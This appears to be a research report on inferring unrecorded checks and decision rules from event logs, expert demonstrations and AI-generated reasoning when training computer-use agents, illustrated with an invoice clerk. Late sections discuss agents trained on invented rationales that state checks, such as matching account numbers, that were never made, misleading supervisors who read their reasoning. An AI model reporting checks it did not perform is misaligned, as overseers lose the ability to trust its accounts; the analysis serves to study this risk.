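Conformance checking starts from the procedure that a company has laid down and looks for cases that depart from it. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, describe three main techniques, all of which would catch the missing approval of invoice 4417:

- Rule-based checking reports a payment without earlier approval.
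- Token replay runs the case through the model, gets stuck before "pay", and has to add a missing token to continue.
- Alignment searches for the permitted sequence closest to the recorded one, and marks "approve" as a step that the model requires but the log lacks.

If every unmatched step costs 1, the alignment score for invoice 4417 is

1 − (cost of the best alignment / cost of the worst) = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8

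because the worst alignment matches none of the two recorded steps with any of the three required ones. The other seven invoices score 1, so the log as a whole scores 0.975. A high average can thus hide a missing control. The clerk's comparison by eye doesn't affect the score at all unless somebody has written it into the model, in which case every invoice fails.

Two written controls are common in purchasing. In a three-way match, somebody compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. The four-eyes principle requires two different people, for example one to enter an invoice and another to approve it. *Process Mining for Financial Auditing* (Jans and Eulerich, 2022) gives the example of an auditor testing whether anyone can enter an invoice and have it paid without a separately approved purchase order. The four-eyes principle is easy to test if the log records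 who did each step. Software can redo the three-way match from stored prices and quantities, but matching figures show only that the invoice would have passed, not that anybody compared them.

This limitation matters less for training an agent than for auditing a clerk. If the system stores the account number on each invoice and the number that was in the supplier file at the time, software can redo the clerk's comparison for all 50,000 payments and find the mismatches, and developers can look at what the clerks did next. This is probably the best use of event logs for recovering failing branches, because the faults are real and nobody warned the clerks about them. If the supplier file holds only the current number, though, older invoices from any supplier that has since changed banks will look like mismatches.

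Audits of real logs have turned up controls that people skipped or could have skipped. *Process Mining in the Finance Domain* describes an invoice process in which a few employees could both check and confirm an invoice, a risk nobody had noticed. Chiu and Jans (2019), in *Process Mining of event logs*, examined the full log of a process at a large European bank and found unusual sequences, weekend activity and staff who broke the rules on separating duties. Mieke Jans explained in a discussion at the BPM Conference that conformance checking often finds more deviations than auditors can inspect by hand. Auditors have to take a sample, or use software to help sort acceptable exceptions from real anomalies.

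### Filling in missing rows

Some cases deviate from the process model only because nobody recorded a step that was done. In *Improving Documentation by Repairing Event Logs*, Rogge-Solti, Mans and colleagues studied surgery at a Dutch hospital where nurses entered each step and its time in a spreadsheet. Only 570 of 1,310 cases fitted the model of the procedure perfectly, and the rest lacked at least one step. Their method aligns each case with the model and picks the most probable path, given how often each branch occurs and how often people forget to record a step. It then estimates when each missing step took place.

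Suppose approval normally comes 10 minutes after registration, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and payment comes 20 minutes after approval, with a standard deviation of 4. Invoice 4417 went from registration to payment in 35 minutes, 5 more than average. If both durations follow bell curves, the best estimate puts the approval at

10 + 5 × 3² / (3² + 4²) = 11.8

minutes after registration. The repaired log would contain a precisely timed approval that may never have happened. Rogge-Solti and colleagues therefore mark inserted rows as artificial and suggest asking staff to confirm them.

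To test the method, they deleted rows from the 570 complete cases and tried to restore them. The procedure has twelve steps that always happen and two optional ones. The method could restore the twelve but not a lone optional step, such as giving antibiotics before the first cut, because the model allows cases without it and no other row depends on it. An unrecorded phone call to a supplier poses the same problem. The rule from decision mining could help, since a new supplier with a £900 invoice and no recorded call would stand out.

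Newer methods learn from past cases and don't need a model of the procedure. Dissegna, Di Francescomarino and Ronzani (2025), in *Graph-based Event Log Repair*, turn each case into a network with a node for every fact about every event, such as the activity, the time or the person responsible. Their graph neural network, SANAGRAPH, passes information between neighbouring nodes and uses it to fill in the blank ones. They compared it on six logs with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a whole case and then reconstructs it. One log covers requests for payment of travel expenses, which is fairly close to the clerk's work. The table gives the percentage of deleted activities that each method restored correctly in that log:

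| Deleted events | Autoencoder | SANAGRAPH |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-numbered | 56.94 | 98.59 |
| Even-numbered | 61.63 | 96.99 |
| Two in every three | 51.14 | 95.04 |
| Random, with 50 percent probability | 91.3 | 75.2 |

Across the six logs, SANAGRAPH did better than the autoencoder in 17 of the 18 comparisons with regular gaps. When the gaps were random, the autoencoder did better on four of the six logs. Random deletion can remove many events in a row, and the tested version of SANAGRAPH passes information only two events in each direction, so a blank in the middle of a long gap receives no useful information.

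The experiments also gave SANAGRAPH the position of every gap, and it can fill a gap only with an activity that occurs somewhere in the log. The clerk's comparison is never logged and leaves no visible gap. This kind of repair cannot restore such a step, however many cases the software learns from. An analyst could add the comparison to the model by hand, and the hospital method would then insert it into every case, but the inserted rows would contain only the analyst's assumption.

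### A missing check or a missing record?

For invoice 4417, somebody may have skipped the approval or forgotten to record it. Let p be the share of cases in which people do a step, and m the share of completed steps that they fail to record. If the row is missing, the chance that somebody nevertheless did the step is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

When an invoice has no recorded approval, the chance that staff approved it anyway depends on how often they approve invoices and how often approvals go unrecorded. If staff approve 99 percent of invoices and forget to record one approval in ten, the chance is about 91 percent. If they approve the same share but the system records approvals automatically and loses only one in 1,000, it is about 9 percent. The two rates can't be worked out from the log alone, because it shows only the share of invoices with a recorded approval, p(1 − m), where p is the share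 approved and m is the share of approvals that go unrecorded. For example, a log with approvals for 89.1 percent of invoices fits equally well with staff who approve 99 percent and forget to record a tenth of those approvals, or staff who approve 89.1 percent and record every one.

Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023), which Handler and Preslmayr of the City of Vienna wrote about a purchasing audit, has examples of both a skipped step and an unrecorded one. About 7 percent of cases began with an invoice, and the order came later. The auditors concluded that some employees had bought things without prior authorisation. In another 1.4 percent, the log contained an order and nothing after it. These orders appeared to have been cancelled without anyone documenting it.

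A later step sometimes shows that an unrecorded step took place. Rogge-Solti and colleagues note that a patient who left the operating room must have entered it, so a missing entry is very likely a documentation error. Likewise, if the payment system releases money only after approval, and invoice 4417 was paid, then it was approved. But the payment doesn't imply that anybody compared the account numbers.

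The reason a row is missing also matters, because the hospital method assumes that the chance of losing a record doesn't depend on the missing information itself. This may be roughly true when nurses forget to record a step, but a clerk who approved an invoice against the rules has a reason to leave no record. When training an agent, it is usually safer to include a quick check even if it is unclear whether people always did it. An unnecessary phone call takes a few minutes, while an agent trained on data that treats forgotten records as skipped checks would learn to skip those checks.

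### Indirect signs of a check

A check that nobody logs may still affect the timing or order of other steps. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi's *Internal Auditing and Process Mining* describes an invoice that Mike entered for $100 at 8:23. John changed the value to $120 at 8:43 and signed the invoice at 8:44. He may have checked the invoice before signing and found a mistake, or he may have been committing fraud. The log doesn't contain his reason for the change.

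Analysts can use time gaps in decision mining by adding waiting times as columns, as Rozinat and van der Aalst suggest, but short checks barely change those times. Suppose a payment takes 30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and comparing the account numbers adds 2 seconds. If clerks make the comparison in half of all payments, an analyst who guessed from a payment's duration alone whether the clerk had made it would be right about 54 percent of the time. Averages are more informative, because a two-second difference between two clerks would usually be detectable with about 400 payments from each, but the slower clerk might just type more slowly.

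Reopened records and screens that somebody viewed without editing are more specific signs, if the system logs them. In *Extended Event Log*, Suleiman and Kassem (2024) propose a log format that lists the smaller steps within each activity and the screens involved. They have built only a demonstration and have not yet evaluated it.

Developers should test such signs before relying on them. They could use an eye tracker in a sample of sessions to count how often clerks viewed the supplier file without comparing the numbers, and how often they compared the numbers without a logged view. They could also examine how clerks handled mismatches already in the log, because the result of a check affects what happens next. Suppose clerks viewed the supplier file in 30 of 50 mismatched cases and held 28 of those invoices, but held only one of the other 20. Viewing the file would then be good evidence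 of a check, but it would be poor evidence if clerks held mismatched invoices equally often with and without a view.

The same comparison works between workers. A clerk who rarely opens the file but holds nearly every mismatched payment must be checking some other way, perhaps on a second monitor. If a clerk opens the file for every payment but holds none of the mismatched ones, an agent should learn the check from another clerk.

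### Getting events from clicks and video

Task mining applies similar methods to finer data, such as clicks, typing and switches between windows. The software groups these actions into tasks and can link them to the event log by invoice number and time. It might show that, between "register" and "pay", the clerk switched to the supplier file for two seconds and copied nothing. Companies often use task mining to find repetitive routines to automate, and for that purpose such a visit looks like noise, as it can when developers clean screen recordings. Developers who want to recover checks should search for these visits, particularly just before steps that are hard to undo.

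Recording work done away from a computer requires a camera. *All Eyes on the Workflow* (Pegoraro, Seng and colleagues, 2026) presents SnapLog, which turns video into an event log. It groups similar neighbouring frames into segments and labels each segment with a classifier that can be adapted to a new setting with only about 15 to 20 labelled videos. In kitchen videos of people baking brownies, the most likely label was correct for 67.1 percent of segments, and the correct label was among the top three for 90.1 percent. In kitchen videos of people cleaning, the figures were 63.8 and 85.4 percent. SnapLog can keep several labels for a segment with their probabilities, so a person could review the doubtful ones before an agent is trained on them.

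Brief checks are likely to disappear before that stage. SnapLog merges every segment below a minimum length into one of its neighbours to avoid too many fragments, and a two-second look could easily fall below that minimum. Longer checks can end up in the wrong place. The researchers built a model of the baking process from a less accurate version's output, and it placed reading the brownie box near the end instead of near the start.

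## Inferring constraints and stopping rules from expert choices

Suppose an event log shows that a clerk always opens the supplier file before paying, although paying straight away would be quicker. The clerk probably has a reason for accepting the delay, and researchers have developed methods for inferring such reasons from experts' choices. Some infer constraints, which are things the expert won't do even when they would be advantageous. Others infer how the expert weighs a wrong decision against a delay or another look at the evidence. Unlike behavioural cloning, both kinds of method need a description of what the expert could have done instead.

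### Which rule would explain the detour?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning searches for the smallest set of forbidden behaviours that explains why an expert passed up actions with higher reward. It assumes that developers already know the reward. Otherwise, many combinations of rewards and constraints could account for the same demonstrations, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

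For the clerk, somebody might set the reward at 3 for paying an invoice immediately, 2 for opening the supplier file and then paying, and 0 for phoning the supplier before paying. The clerk opens the file every time. A common model, called maximum entropy, assumes that experts choose among permitted courses of action with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. The likelihood of the demonstrations D under a set of constraints C is then

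p(D | C) = ∏ exp(r(τ)) · 1_C(τ) / Z_C

where the product runs over the recorded sessions τ, and r(τ) is a session's total reward. The feasibility term 1_C(τ) is 1 if the constraints permit the session and 0 if they don't. Z_C is the sum of exp(r) over everything the constraints permit, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With no constraints, the model predicts that the clerk would open the file in 26 percent of sessions. Forbidding immediate payment raises this to 88 percent, while forbidding the phone call raises it to only 27 percent. The best single explanation is therefore a rule against paying without opening the file. Behavioural cloning would also copy the habit of opening the file, but the inferred rule still applies if the agent finds a new way to do the job, such as a script.

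Like behavioural cloning, the method can't learn a rule against paying on a mismatch if the recordings contain no mismatches. It also can't find a check that leaves no event in the recordings.

Real tasks have too many possible sessions to list. Developers can instead train a neural network φ(s, a) that estimates the probability that action a is permissible in state s, and multiply these values over a session to replace the feasibility term. The training alternates between two agents' worth of evidence, the expert's recordings and a simulated learner's attempts:

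1. Start with no constraints.
2. Train the learner to earn as much reward as it can within the current constraints.
3. Compare its behaviour with the expert's. Lower φ for actions that the learner takes and the expert avoids, and raise it for actions that the expert takes.
4. Go back to step 2, until the learner behaves like the expert.

### A rule or a penalty

Developers could also explain the detour with a penalty for skipping the file. Liu and colleagues show why the choice between a ban and a penalty matters when conditions change. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 and the longer route earns 9, but the expert always takes the longer route. Either a ban on the shortcut or a penalty of 1.5 for taking it would explain this. If the longer route later earns only 8, an agent with the ban still takes the longer route, while an agent with the penalty takes the shortcut, which is worth 8.5 after the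 penalty.

An agent doing a clerk's work might likewise accept the penalty for skipping the supplier file on a busy day, when opening it takes more time. A strict rule is safer for checks that should be done even under pressure, but it can be too rigid if the expert accepts small risks. Some versions of the method therefore use soft constraints, which allow occasional violations as long as they stay below a limit on average.

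### Too many rules fit

Maximum likelihood on its own tends to infer too many bans. In the clerk's case, a ban on immediate payment gives each recorded session a probability of 88 percent. Also banning the phone call raises this to 100 percent. Over 200 sessions, the recordings are about 100 billion times more likely under both bans than under the first alone, because the clerk never needed to phone. An agent that obeyed the second ban couldn't phone a supplier about a forged invoice.

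The usual remedy is to penalise each item on the forbidden list. Liu and colleagues describe an algorithm by Scobee and Sastry that scores a list by the logarithm of the probability of the behaviour it rules out, minus a penalty α for each item. Without constraints, immediate payment would make up 71 percent of the clerk's behaviour and phoning 3.5 percent. Adding phoning to a list that already forbids immediate payment therefore raises the logarithm by only about 0.05, and any larger α leaves phoning permitted. The penalty builds in a preference for short lists, but nothing in the recordings shows that the shortest list is the true one.

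Recordings of several tasks provide actual evidence. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) assume that an expert follows the same rules in every task, just as a visitor should avoid breaking plates both when making toast and when washing up. Their method trains a separate learner for each of K tasks, then looks for one constraint that applies to all of them:

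ĉ = argmax_c (1/K) Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)]

Here c assigns a cost to each action in each state, J is the total expected cost over a task, πₖ is the learner's policy for task k, and πₖᴱ is the expert's. The best constraint is the one that the learners violate most relative to the experts. The clerk might never phone a supplier while paying invoices but do so regularly while updating supplier records. Combining the two tasks would remove the mistaken ban on phoning suppliers.

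Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls for a penalty, and the learner had to infer the walls' locations from experts who avoided them. When the learner trained on one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and then combining them also failed. The learner approximately recovered the maze when it trained on all ten tasks together.

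### How much evidence would settle the rule?

Kim and colleagues prove that the true constraint can be identified exactly, apart from its scale, but only under strict conditions. There must be as many different expert policies as state-action pairs, and each expert must earn the highest reward the constraint allows. The constraint must actually limit each expert, and no expert's behaviour can be a mixture of the others'. A simplified payment system with 50 screens and ten actions on each has 500 state-action pairs, so it would need experts for 500 suitably different tasks.

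The researchers think full identification demands more than necessary, because an agent needs to know the rules only for situations it is likely to enter. If tasks come at random from the same source, a constraint learned from enough of them is guaranteed to keep the agent nearly as safe as the expert on average. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. But an average over tasks, like the average loss in behavioural cloning, can hide a rare failure such as paying a forged invoice.

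Developers may prefer to know how confident they can be in a constraint before they use it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets them choose a confidence level, such as 90 percent. The method then aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. With few demonstrations, the constraint has to be very strict, and the resulting agent may accomplish little. The method compares the agent's performance with a target to show whether developers need more demonstrations. This would help developers decide how many sessions to record with the clerk, although the extra sessions also need to contain different situations.

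Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study the opposite problem, where developers know the constraints and want to infer the reward. They prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward will reliably transfer to environments with new dynamics and new constraints only if developers have recovered it up to an added constant. If developers ignore the constraints and attribute their effect to the reward, the agent can match the expert in the original setting and still behave wrongly elsewhere. For example, an agent might learn that opening the supplier file is valuable in itself, and keep opening it after the company has moved the bank details to another system.

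### Avoiding the point of no return

Even with perfect training, the method may learn a different rule from the one the expert had in mind. A driver who wants to avoid hitting a tree also avoids approaching it too fast to brake in time. Recordings of safe drivers contain neither situation, so they can't show whether the driver's rule forbids both or only the collision. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, the learned constraint covers both.

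Control engineers call the combined region a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the driver can no longer avoid failure. Its size depends on what the vehicle can do. A car with weak brakes needs more distance to stop before the tree, so its tube is larger.

Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars, one able to change speed and direction much more sharply than the other. They trained the method on roughly 200 demonstrations per car, with different starting points and destinations around one circular obstacle. For each car, the method learned a forbidden region that resembled the tube they had calculated directly, and the region was larger for the less agile car. The method made errors partly because the demonstrations covered some areas poorly.

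This matters when developers give the constraint to another agent. If the expert was less agile than the learner, the learner will avoid states that it could handle safely. Suppose the clerk can't withdraw an invoice from the day's payments after 5 p.m., so the clerk never leaves an unconfirmed one in the list at that time. A new system might let an agent withdraw invoices until midnight. With the clerk's constraint, the agent would stop earlier than necessary, which is inconvenient but safe.

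Constraints need more care when the expert can do things the learner can't. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint from an extremely agile expert doesn't make a less agile learner overcautious, provided the learner plans with its own abilities in mind. But suppose the clerk can phone the bank and cancel a transfer within 30 minutes, while the agent can't make phone calls. The clerk's constraint might then allow the release of a doubtful payment. An agent that uses this constraint only to approve one action at a time could release the payment with no way to recover the money.

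Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from experts with different abilities, learning a constraint from each expert, and keeping only the prohibitions that all the constraints share. In an office, the experts could be clerks with different cancellation rights. Developers could also describe states in terms that don't depend on the expert's abilities, such as "the money has reached an unconfirmed account", but they would still need to tell the agent which of its own actions can lead to those states.

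### When does the clerk stop looking?

A constraint determines which actions are allowed, but a clerk also has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In a Bayesian stopping problem, the decision-maker doesn't know the true state, such as whether an invoice is forged. They start with a prior probability and can examine evidence one piece at a time. After each piece, they update the probability by Bayes' rule and choose whether to spend more resources on another look or stop and take a final action.

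When there are two possible states and every look costs the same, the best strategy has two thresholds. The clerk pays the invoice if the probability of forgery is below the lower threshold, holds it if the probability is above the upper one, and looks further otherwise. The same calculation determines whether to check again or stop, because another look is worthwhile only if it could change the final action and the expected benefit justifies the cost.

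The clerk's final actions put limits on the costs involved. Let L be the loss from paying a forged invoice and D the cost of delaying a genuine one, and suppose that holding a forged invoice prevents the loss at no cost. If the clerk believes that the probability of forgery is p, paying costs pL on average and holding costs (1 − p)D. A clerk who pays at a suspicion of 2 percent and holds at 5 percent therefore implies two limits:

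0.02L ≤ 0.98D, so L/D ≤ 49

0.05L ≥ 0.95D, so L/D ≥ 19

The clerk judges a wrong payment to be between 19 and 49 times as bad as a delay. If holding a forged invoice is as bad as delaying a genuine one, the limits become 20 and 50. One more decision at a suspicion of 3 percent would narrow the original range to 19 to 32 if the clerk paid the invoice, or 32 to 49 if the clerk held it.

If the recordings contain only payments, they give only an upper limit on the ratio. As with a check that never failed, a clerk who doesn't care about fraud would have made the same payments, so the ratio could be anything from zero to 49. The upper limit may also be very loose. If the clerk's suspicion never exceeded 0.1 percent, 200 payments show only that the ratio is at most 999.

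The ratio can also reveal a disagreement with the employer. If L is £5,000, the clerk is acting as if a delay costs between £102 and £263. The clerk may know that a delay could upset an important supplier, or may expect the bank to recover most of a stolen payment. But if the only cost of a delay is a £10 phone call, the clerk is accepting more fraud than the employer probably wants, and an agent should use a lower threshold.

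### Inferring looks that nobody recorded

Recordings don't normally show how suspicious the clerk was. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) instead uses the true state and the final action. For the clerk, this means knowing how often forged and genuine invoices were paid or held. The method doesn't require knowing what evidence the clerk saw or how reliable it was.

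One of their conditions, "no improving action switches", requires that the expert couldn't have done better by replacing every instance of one action with another. Suppose a company finds that 40 of 100 held invoices and 10 of 49,900 paid ones were forged. Paying all the held invoices would have been better unless L/D were at least 60/40, or 1.5. Holding all the paid ones would have been better unless L/D were at most 49,890/10, or 4,989. These limits are much wider than 19 to 49 because they average over many invoices, few of which were close decisions. Developers could easily learn more from an interview about borderline cases than from a year of such data.

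Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy need the expert's choices in at least two environments to infer the cost of looking. The available evidence and the cost of each look must be the same in every environment, but the cost of a wrong final action must differ. Their second condition, "no improving action cycles", tests whether the expert could have lowered the total cost by swapping strategies between the environments.

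Small and large invoices could serve as the two environments. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is forged, whatever its size. The clerk pays forged invoices for £100 but holds forged ones for £5,000, and handles genuine invoices of either size correctly. The clerk must somehow be telling forged large invoices from genuine ones, even if the recording shows no difference in clicks. If this unseen check catches every forgery, it would save an average of 10p per small invoice and £5 per large one. The clerk's choices therefore imply that the check costs between 10p and £5.

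Analysts can infer from the outcomes that the clerk made an unrecorded check, but not where the clerk looked, as when they compare how clerks handle mismatches in an event log. The company also has to know which paid invoices were forged, perhaps because suppliers later complained that they hadn't received their money. And forged large invoices must be no easier to recognise than forged small ones, or the difference in outcomes might have nothing to do with how hard the clerk looked.

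Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's conditions are necessary and sufficient. If no costs satisfy them, the choices are inconsistent with optimal stopping. If some costs do, the method returns all of them, because they fit the data equally well. Here "optimal" means only that, in each environment, the expert's strategy does at least as well as the strategies the same expert used in the others. A better strategy might exist that the expert never tried.

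### Accuracy, deadlines and the cost of each check

Experts often choose which check to make as well as when to stop. The clerk could look in the supplier file in seconds, or email the supplier and wait a day. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, model these choices with three kinds of cost:

loss = η_a(x) · [wrong decision] + η_b(x) · [missed deadline] + Σ η_c(λ) · c(λ)

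Each bracket equals 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the checks λ that the expert made, each with a fixed cost c(λ). The weights η show how much the expert cares about accuracy, speed and the cost of checking. The first two weights depend on the true state x, so paying a forged invoice can be worse than holding a genuine one. The deadline is uncertain, and the risk that it arrives can depend on the check, as when waiting for an email reply makes it more likely that a supplier will stop deliveries.

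To infer the weights, the method calculates the expected future loss of each available action under many possible sets of weights. It assumes that the expert usually chooses the action with the lowest expected loss but sometimes chooses a worse one. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the weights and over how consistently the expert chooses well. Developers can see which sets of weights are plausible instead of having to pick one.

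In return, the method needs a detailed record of every check and its result. Developers must also know how reliable each check is, how common each true state is, and how likely each check is to cause a missed deadline. The method could assign a weight to the clerk's glance only if the glance were somehow recorded. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's method works with a less detailed recording, but the company must find out the true state of each invoice.

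### Tests so far

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tested their method on simulated decision-makers. With three environments and 100,000 trials, the set of costs the method returned included the true ones. In a larger test, they simulated 100 environments with 10 million trials and estimated a single value for each cost. The best estimate had an overall error of about 4 percent. But they found it by trying different settings and comparing the results with the true costs, which developers wouldn't know for a real clerk. The company in the earlier example, with 50,000 invoices a year, would also need 200 years to collect 10 million decisions.

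Jarrett and van der Schaar used much smaller samples. In one simulation of 300 medical decisions, their method recovered the preferences of a decision-maker who gave one kind of error three times the weight of the other. In another, it used 300 decisions from a simulated hospital and 1,000 from an unbiased comparison group to detect that the hospital favoured one of two tests for the same disease. The results are encouraging, but the simulated decision-makers had few options, and the researchers knew exactly how the simulation worked.

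The experiments on constraints by Kim and colleagues and by Qadri and colleagues also used trained programs as experts. Liu and colleagues list driving, robot control and sports analytics as practical applications of constraint inference. But recent theoretical work uses settings far from office work. Qadri and colleagues studied a simulated car, and the main example in the first chapter of Krishnamurthy (2025), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, is a radar that adapts to its target.

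Applying constraint inference to a language-model agent could take a lot of compute, because the usual method trains a new policy each time it revises the constraint. Qadri and colleagues limited their demonstrations to about 200 for this reason, even though their policies were tiny neural networks. It would take less compute to infer the clerk's cost ratio, R = L/D, separately and have the agent hold an invoice when the probability of forgery exceeds 1/(1 + R). This would work only if the agent could estimate that probability reasonably well, and a language model's stated confidence may be inaccurate.

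### Experts who don't choose well

All these methods infer reasons from choices, but a tired clerk might skip the supplier file for no good reason, and another might open it out of habit. The standard response is to allow for mistakes. The maximum-entropy model gives worse permitted actions a lower probability instead of ruling them out, so one careless payment doesn't invalidate the whole explanation. Mistakes are still a problem for hard constraints, because if the clerk breaks a rule even once, the feasibility term for that session is zero and a strict version of the method can't infer the rule.

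For constraints, Kim and colleagues' main guarantee for a single task requires the expert to be safe but not to earn the highest possible reward. When they added random noise to the expert's movements, the method didn't recover the exact constraint, but it still produced a policy that performed better than the noisy expert and was just as safe. A slow but careful clerk could therefore be a good source of rules.

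Developers can test whether any set of costs explains an expert's stopping decisions. Suppose a clerk holds invoices at a suspicion of 2 percent but pays equally large ones at 5 percent. The first choice implies that paying a bad invoice costs at least 49 times as much as holding a good one, and the second implies at most 19 times, so no set of costs explains both. Krishnamurthy takes this approach from economics, where researchers test whether a shopper's purchases are consistent before inferring preferences from them. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also explain how to extend their test to experts who are only approximately optimal. A consistently careless clerk can also pass the test, so passing doesn't show that the clerk's preferences are sensible.

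Jarrett and van der Schaar reply that their method describes behaviour without assuming that people perform these calculations. In one example, they simulated a decision-maker that looked only one step ahead, then inferred the weights that would make its behaviour look optimal. The weights correctly showed which diagnosis it treated as more important to get right. This is useful for comparing clerks or finding hidden biases. But if developers give the weights to an agent that plans further ahead, the agent might act differently from the clerk whose choices produced them.

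The hardest errors to deal with are mistaken beliefs. Suppose the clerk underestimates the risk of forgery by a factor of three, so that invoices they rate at 2 and 5 percent have real risks of 6 and 15 percent. The clerk still considers a wrong payment to be 19 to 49 times as bad as a delay. But developers who use the real risks will infer a ratio between 5.7 and 15.7, and conclude that the clerk cares much less about fraud than they really do.

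An agent with accurate risk estimates and the lower ratio would start holding invoices at a forgery risk somewhere between 6 and 15 percent, repeating the clerk's mistake. With the ratio the clerk believes in, it would start between 2 and 5 percent and correct the mistake. We can't separate the clerk's beliefs and priorities from choices alone, but an interviewer can help by asking, for a few borderline invoices, "How likely did you think it was that this one was forged?"

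## Reconstructing unrecorded reasoning with language models

Asking the clerk about every borderline invoice takes up the clerk's time and the developers'. Some developers use a cheaper method called rationale reconstruction, in which a language model is given a recorded action and generates reasoning that might have led to it. Wang and colleagues did this for the OpenCUA dataset at an average cost of 60 cents per task, while analysing expert interviews can take many hours per procedure. If the model adds "the account numbers match, so I can pay" before each of the clerk's 200 payments, the training data will include the comparison, but the model cannot determine whether the clerk made it.

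### A thought for every click

OpenCUA's reflector filters out steps and describes what each correct action changed on the screen. The same language model also serves as generator and summarizer. The generator writes the reasoning that comes before the action. It receives the goal, the earlier actions and reflections, the screenshots and the action itself. A red marker shows where the person clicked. The reflector then checks that the generator's text agrees with the screenshot and the action. The summarizer rewrites the annotator's task description as a more precise goal and scores the demonstration for efficiency, difficulty and how well it fits that goal.

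Each finished step has up to three layers: a description of the screen, a thought, and a one-line action. The thought covers earlier steps, whether the last one worked, and the plan for the next one.

Agents trained on this data learn to comment on their own work. In one published run, an OpenCUA agent had to install a browser extension from a folder on the desktop. It began most of its thoughts by confirming that the last click had worked. When it strayed into Chrome's web store, it called this "a good start", and when a sign-in page appeared, it wrote that this "makes sense". It then wrote that it might not need to sign in, went back and found the right menu. The comments helped it recover, but they were too approving at first.

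A model trained on about 27,000 demonstrations without the added reasoning, using just pairs of screenshots and actions, completed only 4.4 percent of OSWorld tasks. The full recipe reached 18.5 percent with about the same number of demonstrations, but it also changed how much history the model received and what other data was used in training.

A closer comparison kept the model and the 17,000 demonstrations the same and changed only the style of reasoning. The agent succeeded on 11.5 percent of tasks with the shorter reasoning of an earlier system and 15.3 percent with OpenCUA's reflective reasoning, a difference of about 14 tasks out of 369. Wang and colleagues suspect the agent had become better at correcting itself, but this experiment measured only task success.

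They also varied what a trained agent wrote before acting. It completed 16.9 percent of tasks when it wrote only the action, 18.5 percent when it wrote a thought first, and 17.6 percent when it wrote a thought and described the screen. The thought added only 1.6 points, so an agent that writes "the numbers match" isn't necessarily relying on that sentence. When they studied the agent's errors, they found that it could insert text one character away from the right place and still judge the step correct. In an account number, that mistake could send money to the wrong account.

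A much stronger agent now uses the same approach. In *Qwen-CUA*, Bai, Bai, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing long tasks on personalised desktops and in specialist software. They say these recordings naturally include people recovering from errors and checking the final result. The annotators didn't explain each step, so a language model wrote the reasoning from the earlier steps, the current screen and the recorded action. A filter then removed reasoning that was inconsistent with the screen or with what the person did.

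Bai and colleagues say that this reasoning teaches the agent to verify its work, but they report no separate test of its effect in the main text. Qwen-CUA scores 86.2 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, compared with 73.3 percent for the general model Qwen3.7. Qwen-CUA's training also included reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, which may account for much of the gain.

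One result on MyPCBench, which tests work with a simulated person's files and accounts, gives some reason for doubt. Qwen-CUA completed 58.7 percent of all tasks perfectly, compared with 51.6 percent for Qwen3.7. But in the category called "contradiction", presumably tasks where the records conflict, Qwen-CUA scored 31 percent and Qwen3.7 scored 38 percent. The benchmark has only 184 tasks in nine categories, so the gap there may be just one or two tasks. Still, this category sounds closest to the clerk's mismatch, and Qwen-CUA showed no improvement on it.

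Qwen-CUA can also pause to ask the user for information or confirmation, which OpenCUA's action list doesn't allow. Bai and colleagues built practice tasks for this, in which a simulated user knows a missing fact and reveals it only if the agent asks. The agent learns when to stop from tasks that require it, so nobody has to guess when the people in the recordings would have stopped.

### Reasons written backwards

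The generator is given the clerk's action before it writes the clerk's reasoning. If both account numbers are on the screen and the clerk presses "pay", it could write "the form is complete, so I'll pay" or "the account numbers match, so I'll pay". Both fit the screen and the action, so a consistency filter would keep either one. The generator's choice depends on what it has already learned about paying invoices, so it would probably write the same thoughts for a careless clerk as for a careful one. People also make up reasons for what they did, but they at least have some memory of doing it.

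An invented check can still be a good one, but inventing its result is more dangerous. Suppose the supplier file was on an unrecorded second monitor, and the generator writes "the details match the supplier file". An agent trained on 200 such examples may learn to write that sentence whenever it is about to pay. A supervisor reading its reasoning would then think the agent had checked the file, even if it hadn't.

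The problem remains even if both numbers are visible. Let z be the thought before an action a, and s everything the agent sees, including the instruction and the history. Training then raises

log P(z | s) + log P(a | s, z)

In all 200 recordings, z is "the numbers match" and a is "pay". An agent that compares the numbers gets the same score as one that always writes "the numbers match", so adding the thoughts does not resolve the ambiguity of behavioural cloning.

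Quoting both numbers doesn't show that the agent compared them. To write "the invoice ends in 4821 and the file ends in 4821", the agent has to read one of the numbers, but it can copy the digits twice without looking at the other. On a genuine invoice the numbers match, so the copied digits are always correct. Developers could ask for a detail that appears only in the supplier file, such as the date the bank details were last changed. This would show that the agent had read the file, but only an invoice with a mismatch would show whether it had compared the numbers.

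### Sequences and loops, but no branches

One way to limit invention is to write down only what the recording supports. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Task Model Induction, a method that turns raw recordings into structured descriptions of the work.

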